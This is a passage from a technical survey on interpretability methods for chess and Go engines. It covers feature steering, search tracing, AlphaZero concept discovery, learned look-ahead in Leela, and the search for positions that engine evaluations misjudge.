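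Even a positive result would leave open the most interesting question, which is why the network rates a position highly. The two features are in the last layer, so they may only pass on an evaluation that earlier layers have already computed. Answering the question would require finding which earlier features activate them.

Some studies have examined the value output directly, but they started from the input. Zhou and colleagues divided KataGo's value among combinations of stones. *Visualization Methods for the Decision-Making Basis of Shogi AI Moves* highlights the attacks between pieces that matter most to the program dlshogi and reports that the most important one strongly affects both the value and the priors.

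### Changing a feature

Researchers call this kind of intervention feature steering. If h is the list of activations on a square, a is the strength of a feature there and d is its direction, the new activations are

h′ = h + αad

Setting α to −1 removes the feature's contribution, setting it to 1 doubles it, and setting it to −2 reverses its direction without changing its size. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the effect on a move is the change in that move's probability.

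Lin and colleagues use steering to build what they call reasoning pathways. For a given move, they switch off each active feature in turn and keep those that change the move's probability most. They then switch off the earlier features one by one to see which later ones depend on them, and draw the result as a diagram with arrows.

The pathways for the network's top two moves were largely separate. Among the 100 most influential features for each move, the average overlap was 7.05% of the combined set, or about 13 shared features. Random choice would give 0.17%. The overlap was greatest, at 13.7%, when both moves started from the same square. In deeper layers, more of the influential features were on the move's starting and destination squares. BT4's design encourages this, since it computes each move's probability from those two squares.

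Like other edits to activations, steering needs to be compared with random changes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It studies Maia-2, which predicts the moves of players at a chosen rating, on over a million positions where the model blunders at low rating settings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate whatever the setting, so the weaker play did not come from a loss of this information.

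The researchers then strengthened the features most closely associated with the relevant concept, such as a threat to a particular piece. At settings below 1200, this steering raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%. Steering with random features raised it to only 16.3%, so most of the improvement must depend on which features the researchers chose. Retraining only the last layer raised it to 82.8%, so the activations contained much more useful information than steering brought out. The researchers did not test whether steering also improves the predicted value.

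The same approach works for larger components. In *One attention head carries knight forks*, Litman switched off individual attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, in Maia-3. Across hundreds of positions with a knight fork, removing one head caused a loss of 2.78 logits, while removing any other head in that layer caused a loss of at most 0.14. A loss of 2.78 logits makes a move about 16 times less probable relative to moves whose logits don't change.

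### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues' most detailed example is a position where BT4 ranks a checkmate second. White's queen on h3 can take the pawn on h7 with mate, supported by the bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 can't defend h7 because Black's own knight on g7 is in the way. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for taking on d7 with the queen. The failure is unusual because the network solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

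The first experiments confirm that the relevant pieces affect the network's output. Three Lorsa features carry information from the bishop on d3 to h7. When the researchers blocked this connection in all three, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. With α at −2 it fell to 0.7%, but this setting reverses the features, so the result doesn't measure how much the network normally relies on them. Another Lorsa feature marks the squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

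A transcoder feature in the first layer detects the player's own pawns with 100% precision and recall. When the researchers switched it off only on g2, where White has a pawn that plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mate rose to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect. The table gives each move's logit, followed by its probability.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature switched off |
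|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 (28.8%) | 3.59 (91.7%) | 3.53 (90.6%) |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 2.26 (35.8%) | −2.29 (0.26%) | −0.79 (1.20%) |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 (26.1%) | −1.42 (0.61%) | −2.24 (0.28%) |

Switching off the feature raised the mating move's probability more by lowering the logits of its two rivals than by raising its own. The mating move's logit rose by 1.49, while the rivals' logits fell by 3.05 and 4.19. The mating move's probability would have risen to about 64% if only its own logit had changed, and to about 72% if only the rivals' logits had changed.

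The researchers conclude that BT4 overrates the pawn's defensive role, which makes it play too cautiously and miss an immediate win. But the pawn does protect the queen on h3 and shield White's king, so without it, any move that doesn't end the game at once is riskier. The two rival moves may have lost probability simply because they really are worse on that board. In that case, the result doesn't show that the network misjudged the pawn in the original position. Searching the board without the pawn would show how much worse the two moves become.

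Two follow-up experiments only weakly support the proposed chain of causes. Switching off the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, which the researchers interpret as the network no longer treating the queen as protected. But steering that later feature directly (α = −2) raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points. A feature for checks by an enemy rook or queen also moved from g2 to g7. Copying its original activation to g7 lowered the probability of taking the knight there from 35.8% to 32.6%. Most of the rise from 28.8% to 90.6% must have come through other features or many small changes together.

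The intervention shows that the network's choice of move depends on its representation of the pawn. However, a first-layer detector is so close to the input that switching it off is almost the same as removing the piece, so occlusion would have given nearly the same answer. Later features, such as the one for rook coverage, provide information that changing the pieces alone cannot isolate.

The experiment also did not test the evaluation. BT4's value for the original position may already have been close to 1, just as Leela's value output usually favored the right move in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied. Switching off the pawn feature might make the mate more probable but lower the value, since White would appear to have one pawn fewer. Recording the value before and after the intervention would settle this. In a real game, the wrong ranking would probably do no harm, because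 the search normally visits a move with a prior of 28.8% early, and Leela scores checkmate exactly.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The dictionary only approximates the network. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the typical error was less than 30% of the size of the original output in every module, and the features explained more than 60% of the variance. Lorsa performed worst in the middle layers. Steering doesn't add this error to the network's calculation, because it changes the original activations and leaves the rest unchanged. But a pathway can't include anything the dictionary missed, and the diagrams keep only the most influential features, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that two parts of the calculation are unconnected.

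Many features also have no description. Some are active almost everywhere, and some may represent patterns that people don't recognise. Half a million features are too many to name by hand, and language models still describe them unreliably, even when given the board, the active squares and the squares that contribute most. Lin and colleagues found many features easier to interpret as part of a pathway than alone. However, seeing the pathway also makes it easier for researchers to choose a meaning they expect, so they need to test these descriptions on other positions.

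Researchers have so far applied the full method to only one network, BT4. It should work on other transformers in principle, but the numbers in this section depend on the network's design. BT4 and Maia-3 both keep a separate list of activations for each square, which is why a shaded square is so informative. Maia-2 does not, because its attention works on whole channels instead of squares, so Jiao and colleagues had to identify its features by comparing them with labels for entire positions.

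## Tracing how scores and move probabilities direct the search

Removing a piece or switching off a feature shows what a network's output for one position depends on. The program's move also depends on the search, which uses the network's outputs for thousands of other positions. Tracing a search means recording those outputs and following how they lead to the chosen move.

### Logging a Monte Carlo tree search

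1. Fix the settings. Set a number of rounds instead of a time limit, use one processor, and turn off anything random or adaptive. Sandmann and colleagues describe several such features in Leela: random noise on the root's priors in training games, an optional temperature that flattens or sharpens the priors, an optional preference for shorter wins, and a rule that ends the search once no other move can catch the leader.
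2. Log the prior of every legal move, as the search uses it.
3. Make each legal move on the board, run the network on the resulting position, and log its value with the sign reversed. This is the leaf score that the search would receive on its first visit to the move.
4. Run the search and save every move's visit count N and backed-up value Q after 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds.
5. Map the visits by drawing an arrow for each move, with a width proportional to its share of them. Do the same for the positions after the most visited moves to see which lines the search explored.
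6. Replace all the priors with equal ones and rerun the search. Then restore the priors, replace the values, and rerun it again.

A move's share of the visits is easiest to interpret when compared with its prior. If all moves had the same value, the selection rule would equalize P/(1 + N) across moves, and each move's share would settle at its prior. A difference between a move's share and its prior therefore reflects the values.

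| What the log shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High prior, small share of visits | The search found poor values after the move |
| Low prior, large share of visits | Good values attracted the search |
| Good leaf score, no visits | The prior is too low for the number of rounds |
| Q far from the leaf score | Positions further down the line changed the assessment |

### Replacing the priors or the values

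Suppose White can choose between a rook move, a pawn move and a knight sacrifice. C is 1.5, the program counts an unvisited move as 0, and each move's value stays the same throughout the search. The selection rule then gives approximately these visit counts:

| | Rook move | Pawn move | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Value | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Visits after 100 rounds | 54 | 7 | 39 |
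| The same with equal priors | 18 | 13 | 69 |
| The same with equal values | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Visits after 1,000 rounds, original priors and values | 186 | 23 | 791 |

After 100 rounds, the program plays the rook move because it has the most visits, even though the sacrifice has a higher value. It chooses the rook move because of the priors. If the priors were equal, it would play the sacrifice, whereas making the values equal would not change its choice. After 1,000 rounds, the sacrifice's higher value outweighs the priors, and the program plays the sacrifice.

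In a real search, changing the priors also changes the values, because the search reaches different positions further down. Replacing the priors only at the root, and then throughout the tree, separates this effect from the priors' direct effect on the search. When replacing the values, it is best to keep those of checkmates and rule-based draws unchanged, since the network doesn't score them.

Sandmann and colleagues replaced Leela's priors in this way. They took puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong, which they call "forgotten", and ran the engine with the final layer's priors and then with those from the layer before it. Leela solved these puzzles given enough rounds of search, but it needed more rounds with the final layer's priors. In puzzles where the final layer ranks the right move first, its priors helped the search.

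### A move that the search never tries

A low prior can delay a move for so long that the search ends first. Let C be 1.5 again, and let move A have a prior of 0.6 and a steady value of 0.10. Move B has a low prior p, and the program assumes that it is worth 0 until the first visit. If the other moves are ignored, B gets its first visit once A has had n visits, where n is the smallest number for which

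1.5 p √n > 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √n / (1 + n)

This happens after about 138 visits to A with a prior of 0.01, and after about 5,580 with a prior of 0.001. The delay grows so quickly because B's bonus must make up the 0.10 difference in value, and the bonus rises only with the square root of n. When that difference is most of what the bonus must make up, a prior ten times smaller can make the delay up to a hundred times longer.

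Now suppose the network would give B a value of 0.90. With the prior of 0.01, B receives every round after its first visit and overtakes A after about 277 rounds. With the prior of 0.001, a search of 5,000 rounds never evaluates B, so the program plays A even though the network would have scored B much higher.

An unvisited move therefore need not have a low score. Step 3 of the procedure catches such cases because it evaluates every legal move once. The delay also depends on the value the program assumes for unvisited moves. With a prior of 0.01, B would wait for about 285 visits to A if the program assumed a value of −0.10 for it, and about 60 if it assumed 0.10. Moves with reasonable priors, such as the mate in one that BT4 ranked second, are hardly delayed.

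### When priors and values disagree

The example requires a network that gives a move a low prior and the position after it a high value. Nothing in AlphaZero's training rules this out, because the loss has separate terms for the two outputs and no term that makes them agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the disagreement. They first turned the values into move probabilities:

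π_v(a) = exp v(s_a) / Σ exp v(s_b)

Here v(s_a) is the network's value for the position after move a, and the sum runs over all legal moves b. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's visit shares and these probabilities. It is zero if the two are identical.

Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style programs on Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4 × 4 version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the researchers could compare the network's values with the true results. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the program soon played optimally when it searched for 25 rounds. Yet in about 4% of all legal positions, its value was almost as wrong as possible, such as a near-certain loss for a won position. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. In one example, the network's priors favored a winning move, but its value indicated a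 loss. Leela's forgotten puzzles usually show the opposite, with a mistaken prior and a better value.

The researchers describe these errors as masked by search. Good moves are consequently weak evidence that the static scores behind them are right.

Their measure can be well above zero even when the search and the values agree completely. Values lie between −1 and 1, so the formula for π_v can never make one move overwhelmingly probable. Take a Connect Four position with seven legal moves, of which one wins and six lose. A perfect network gives the winning move a value of 1 and the others −1, so π_v for the winning move is only 0.55. If the search spends all its visits on that move, the divergence is still 0.59. For comparison, Grupen and colleagues report an average of 0.975 for Connect Four, on positions they had selected for large value errors.

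The same flaw may explain one of their results. A network trained from random starting positions had accurate values but still a high divergence, which they take as proof that accuracy and agreement are different. Checking how often the most visited move also has the best leaf score would avoid the problem.

### Tracing an alpha-beta search

An alpha-beta search has no visit counts, but a program can log comparable information for each position it reaches:

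- the remaining depth, and alpha and beta on arrival
- the static score
- the order in which it tried the moves, and the move that caused a cut-off, if any
- the score it returned, and whether that score is exact or only a bound

The last item is easy to overlook. In the small tree used earlier to explain minimax (leaves of +30 and +50 after one move, −20 and +400 after the other), the program stops searching the second move when it reaches the −20, which shows only that the move is worth −20 or less. A log that recorded −20 as the move's exact score would be misleading.

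White's choice would change if the +30 leaf fell by more than 50, the +50 leaf fell by more than 70, or the −20 leaf rose by more than 50. Changing the +400 leaf alone could not alter it. So changing any of three of the four static scores could change the move, not only the one that supplies the searched score.

Move order plays a role similar to that of the priors. Stockfish's network does not order the moves itself, but its scores influence the order. Chess programs normally search to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, and begin each new search with the best move from the last one. In plain alpha-beta search, a bad order slows the search without changing the result at a fixed depth, so a program with a time limit searches less deeply.

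Move order matters more in Stockfish because its additional cuts can apply to moves near the end of the list or to moves whose static score looks too far below alpha. A sacrifice is vulnerable to both kinds of cut because it lowers the static score at first and its benefit may not appear for several plies. The search can miss it for much the same reason it can miss move B, even though the network would score the final position of the line correctly.

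An investigator can separate these effects by using one evaluation function for the leaves and another for ordering and cuts, then swapping them. The program should clear its table of stored results between runs so that scores don't carry over. If a new order changes the chosen move even at a fixed depth, the additional cuts are the likely cause, and the investigator can check this by switching them off.

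### Concepts from AlphaZero's search trees

A trace explains one decision, so researchers have also treated search lines as data to find out what good lines have in common. This approach is promising because AlphaZero-style Hex programs began to use concepts in their search before they used them in their priors.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses but human players don't. They began with positions from its games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they ran MCTS and compared the line it chose with worse lines from the same search tree, some of which branched off only after several moves. They left out pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts because the choice between them may have been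 arbitrary.

For each concept they then looked for a vector v in the network's activations that separates the lines at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

The activations after t moves are z⁺ in the chosen line and z⁻ in a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions, so an implementation must also require a minimum difference between the two sides of the inequality.

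Most of the vectors were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only vectors that they could reconstruct more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

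The student learned more from a concept's positions than from random ones. However, it also did better on random test positions after studying the concept's positions than after studying random ones. The selected positions may therefore be better training material regardless of the concept they share.

The evidence for novelty is also indirect. Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In the last layer that the value and the priors share, the activations from AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions, while those from the human positions spanned 7,857. This suggests AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but a direction in activation space need not correspond to a chess idea.

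An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), tested whether such vectors influence the network's moves. The researchers took puzzles with known strategic themes and pushed the network's activations towards the vector for each theme. AlphaZero then gave the right move the highest prior more often, especially with vectors that separated new examples well. Humans had labeled these themes, so the experiment supports the method but doesn't show that the newly discovered vectors affect AlphaZero's play.

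### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's lines for these puzzles, without a description of the concepts, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

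| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

One puzzle shows why a concept of this kind is hard to find in a single position. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The extra move makes sense only because of a line in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. That sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but loses otherwise.

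Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small, because a net gain of eleven puzzles with this split implies at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly than the paper suggests.

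It is harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. The researchers acknowledge that the study may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although the researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for one set of concepts and then solved puzzles on another. If that group had improved as much as the grandmasters, the specific concepts would not explain the grandmasters' improvement.

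Some lessons clearly failed. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues describe a concept about gaining space instead of winning back material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one example before the lesson. After the lesson, he rejected the right pawn move in another puzzle because Black could try to hold on to the extra material.

### Contrasting better and worse lines with an autoencoder

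The method of Schut and colleagues fits one vector at a time. Poupart's *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* tries to find many features at once. The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position from a better or worse line. Its 2,048 features fall into two groups, c for what the two lines share and d for what distinguishes them. Besides the usual penalties, training reduces

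‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where the plus and minus signs mark the better and the worse line. The first term is small if the c features have the same strengths in both lines. The second multiplies the strengths of each d feature in the two lines, so it is small if no d feature is active in both.

Poupart picked out examples by hand, including a feature that seems to respond to protected pieces and another that seems to respond to threats by a rook. Other features responded only to a particular square or a single line of play.

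If the d features capture what makes one line better, a simple probe should be able to use them to tell the lines apart. On unseen positions, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.566 with the d features and 0.537 with the c features. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. The paper's text says that the c features did better, which contradicts its table.

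The labels may partly explain the poor result. Poupart built the lines move by move from the network's raw outputs, using a weighted sum of value and prior, rather than taking them from a full tree search. Even the best weighting produced slightly weaker play on average than the priors alone, so many of the "better" lines may not have been better. Repeating the experiment with lines from a long search would be a fairer test of the method.

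### Looking ahead inside the network

All these traces treat the network as scoring a position without looking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this is true of Leela's network when it runs without search.

To find puzzles that call for calculation, the researchers started with 900,000 from Lichess and discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They kept only those in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White plays a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4.

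If the network considers this line, it might store information about the rook's future move on h4, even though nothing has happened there yet. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the solution for Leela but hardly affected the smaller network. They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from the altered position into the original and measured the effect on the right move.

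In the tenth layer, patching the destination square of the third ply (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

Two further experiments traced how information moves through the network. One attention head often passes information from the destination of the third ply back to the destination of the first. The researchers set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. They also found heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks. When they blocked these heads from carrying information away from the third ply's destination in puzzles with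 longer solutions, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

A probe given the destination of the first move predicted the destination of the third ply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

These results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but they don't show that it works through the moves in order. It might instead recognise a familiar mating pattern that includes h4. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't describe the algorithm. They also studied only one line per position, so the network may not compare alternatives as a search does.

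The results also depend on which puzzles were selected. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were much weaker in puzzles where the two squares differ, and ordinary positions may involve even less look-ahead.

### Does the look-ahead decide the move?

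Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same tests to their forgotten puzzles and found look-ahead there too. The destination of the third ply again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, removing the connection between the two squares lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so even this small probability came largely from look-ahead.

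The researchers conclude that learned "priors" override the result. Here "priors" means general preferences for certain kinds of move, not the move priors that guide MCTS. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the right move still ranked first just before the last feed-forward step, so the change often happens at the very end.

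To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the effect of random shifts. The weight the network gives to safety therefore affects these decisions.

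But the shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. The shift may make the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because many of their solutions are sacrifices. Comparing whole games played with and without the shift would show how much it weakens ordinary play.

The last layer overrides some correct sacrifices, but it makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament where each layer played the move it ranked first, the final output was rated 2268 and the layer before it 1670.

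The two studies agree more than the title *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* suggests. Jenner and colleagues found that look-ahead contributes to the choice of move, and Sandmann and colleagues confirmed this even where the network chose the wrong move. They disagree mainly about how well look-ahead predicts the move. With nearly the same filters, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 solved puzzles, fewer than three for every forgotten one, so an investigator who found the right continuation inside the network would often be wrong to expect the right move.

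### What a static score already contains

Leela's value and priors come from the same 15 layers, followed by a small separate part for each. Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions, this time measuring the predicted chance of winning, and found the same patterns. In the selected puzzles, the value therefore depends on information about a move two plies later.

The program computes a static score without making any moves first, but the score can still include the expected result of a short line of play. An attribution map may therefore give a rook a high value because of a mate it will deliver two plies later rather than its current activity.

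The number of plies in a trace also becomes ambiguous. If a search reaches a position four plies ahead and the network accounts for two more, the value reflects six plies of play along that line. A one-ply search that agrees with the static score only weakly confirms that score, because the score may already account for the same reply.

An investigator can test whether a static score depends on a later move by changing a detail that matters only when that move is played. In the example with the mate on h4, one could add a black piece that guards h4 and compare the scores before and after. The extra piece also changes the material, so the test needs a control in which the same piece stands where it doesn't guard h4. If the score falls much further when h4 is guarded than in the control, it depended on the rook's future move.

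## Finding positions the evaluation misjudges

A network can score ordinary positions well and still be badly wrong about a few rare kinds. The samples used to build a surrogate model, train a probe or visualize a feature may not include any of these positions, so an investigator has to look for them. The investigator can compare static scores with a more reliable reference, construct positions that push the score to an extreme, or train an opponent that wins by exploiting the errors.

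### Comparing static scores with a reference

1. Record the static score of every position in a large sample.
2. Get a reference score for each position from a long search. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, an endgame tablebase (a stored table of solved positions) gives the exact result.
3. Convert both scores to expected results, so that hopelessly lost positions don't dominate the list.
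4. Subtract the reference from the static score and sort by the difference. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used the 99.95th percentile as its cut-off for extreme errors.
5. Group the worst errors by what the positions have in common, and check how common each group is in the whole sample.

Pálsson and Björnsson's comparison of Stockfish's two evaluations was a search of this kind, with each function serving as the other's reference.

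Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on millions of solved endgames with three or four pieces. They mainly counted wrong moves, but for four positions they also reported the network's value after competing moves. In the table, a value of 1 means a win for the player who has just moved, and 0 means a draw.

| Pieces besides the kings | Move | True result | Network's value | Error |
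|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | Qg1 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| | Qa1 | 0 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| Queen against queen | Kb5 | 1 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
| | Kd6 | 0 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| Pawn against rook | Kd3 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| | Kd5 | 1 | 0.39 | −0.61 |
| | Kc3 | 0 | 0.91 | +0.91 |
| Pawn against pawn | d4 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| | Kb3 | 0 | 0.15 | +0.15 |

The largest error is for Kc3. White's pawn is one step from promotion, but Black can move the rook to b6. If White then promotes to a queen, the rook gives check on c6, and capturing it stalemates Black and draws the game. One example doesn't establish that Leela's network fails to account for stalemates. The next step would be to collect every position with this trick from the tablebase and check whether the network overrates most of them.

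A large error does not always lead to a bad move. The value after Qg1 is 0.65 too low, but it is still higher than the value after Qa1, so the search soon prefers the winning move. In the pawn ending, the values of d4 and Kb3 differ by only 0.04, but they are in the wrong order. Leela chose the drawing move after 1,600 rounds of search and did not switch to d4 until about 2,700. In the position with the stalemate trick, it needed about 12,000 rounds to find a win.

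*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) groups the engines' mistakes in won endgames by whether White was attacking Black's last pawn. With a queen and rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in 87% of Stockfish's mistakes and 57.5% of the positions it played correctly. From these figures, Stockfish's error rate was about 0.39% when the pawn was attacked, about five times the 0.08% when it was safe.

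Sadmine and colleagues also describe the shares as very high for both engines in two similar endgames, but in those endgames attacked pawns were less common among the mistakes than among the correct moves. The Stockfish results have another weakness. The researchers set the engine's strength to 2850 Elo, and if they did this with its built-in limit, which makes it play weaker moves on purpose, some of the mistakes did not come from its evaluation.

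### When the reference is wrong too

A long search scores its leaves with the same evaluation function, so if the function misjudges a pattern that stays on the board throughout the search, every leaf's score contains the same error. The static and searched scores then agree, and the position never appears on the list.

The search can also introduce errors. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position that White can win. At a nominal depth of 30 plies, the engine still scored it at −2.84 pawns. In a corrected version, the forced mate is 30 plies deep, but the engine didn't find the right move until a nominal depth of 37. The paper attributes the delay to the rules that focus the search on promising branches.

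A tablebase avoids both problems, but only for endgames. Elsewhere, a different engine is a better reference than a longer search by the same one. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives an example from a game that Stockfish 8 lost to AlphaZero. Stockfish 14 identifies one of Stockfish 8's moves as a crucial mistake, while Stockfish 8 still rates its own position as slightly better.

Another method needs no reference. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares scores for pairs of positions that should score the same. For example, a chess position and its left-right mirror image have the same value if neither side can castle. If an engine gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The test also misses any error that affects both positions equally.

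### Constructing extreme states

In research on image networks, activation maximisation starts with random noise and changes the pixels to increase a chosen output. The equivalent for an evaluation function v is to search for the position s that maximises v(s). In chess, this would probably find a position where one side has nine queens, and the high score would be correct. A search for errors should instead maximise v(s) − V(s), where V(s) is a reference score.

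Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that plain activation maximisation failed even for video games. The images it produced looked nothing like the game, whatever standard corrections they tried. They therefore trained a second network, a generator g, on 10,000 frames of play. It turns a short list of numbers x into a game image. They then adjusted x by gradient descent to minimise

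E(x) = T(q(g(x))) + αR(x)

Here q gives the agent's value for each action, and T is the target. R penalises lists unlike those the generator normally receives, and α sets the weight of the penalty. To find states that the agent considers bad, the target is

T = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

This is close to the highest action value when β is large, so minimising it finds states where even the best action has a low value.

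In the game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated states that maximised the value of each action in turn. Many showed very little oxygen, including those for actions other than moving up. They inferred that the agent had not learned when to surface. When they then watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death.

They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. The states with the lowest expected return showed other cars and traffic lights, but none showed a car about to hit a person. In a second simulator, where pedestrians stepped out without looking, the agent ran them over. This second test established the fault. The sixteen images shown for this agent would be weak evidence alone, because a generator trained on scenes with careful pedestrians may rarely produce dangerous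 ones.

The generator can also lose details that matter. On reconstructed frames, the agent kept its full score in Pong, but its score in Q*bert fell from 64 to 31. A strange evaluation of a generated image could therefore result from errors in the generator.

### Why board positions are harder to construct

Gradient ascent is harder to apply to chess positions than to images. An image is still an image after a small change to every pixel, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps, but each chess input must be 0 or 1. Gradient ascent might end with 0.6 of a bishop on c4 and parts of a king on three squares, and rounding these numbers could change the score completely. The rounded position must also be legal, with one king per side and the player who has just moved not in check. Even a legal change to one square can turn a win into a loss, so the search has to recompute the reference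 score at every step.

An alternative is to start from a real position and move one piece at a time to any empty square, keeping the legal change that most increases the evaluation's error. With ten pieces and 54 empty squares, each step has 540 possible changes, including illegal ones. An NNUE could score them all in under a millisecond, so the reference searches would take most of the time.

Another way to find misjudged positions is to reach new ones by playing legal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses this approach on chess models trained on sequences of moves. One of its attacks chooses the legal move that maximises the error of a probe that reads the board from the model's activations. These are sequence models, not evaluation functions, but the method would work with an evaluation error in place of the probe's.

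### Adding meaningless stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for evaluation errors in positions close to those from real Go games. They added one stone, or one of each color, where the addition should make no difference. They used KataGo with 800 rounds of search as their reference.

Let v be the tested program's estimate of the chance of winning, from 0 to 1, and V the reference. If s is the original position and s′ the changed one, an attack on the value succeeds when

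|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1, |v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

Adding the stones hardly changes the reference's evaluation, but the program's goes from roughly right to badly wrong. Each added stone must also be worth no more than a pass. The reference can share the network's error, so Lan and colleagues made it also consider the move that was best before the change.

Running the reference on every altered position would take too long. But the first and third conditions can both hold only if v(s′) differs from V(s) by at least 0.4. Checking this requires only the quick network score of the new position, and the check eliminated more than 99% of the candidates.

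Without search, KataGo's value network failed on at least one position in 99% of the games with one added stone and in 100% with two. The table shows how search affected the two-stone attack on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

| KataGo's rounds of search | Games with a badly wrong value | Games with a badly wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
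| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These percentages are the share of games with at least one failure. An average game had about 600,000 altered positions, so the results don't mean that a typical extra stone causes KataGo to fail.

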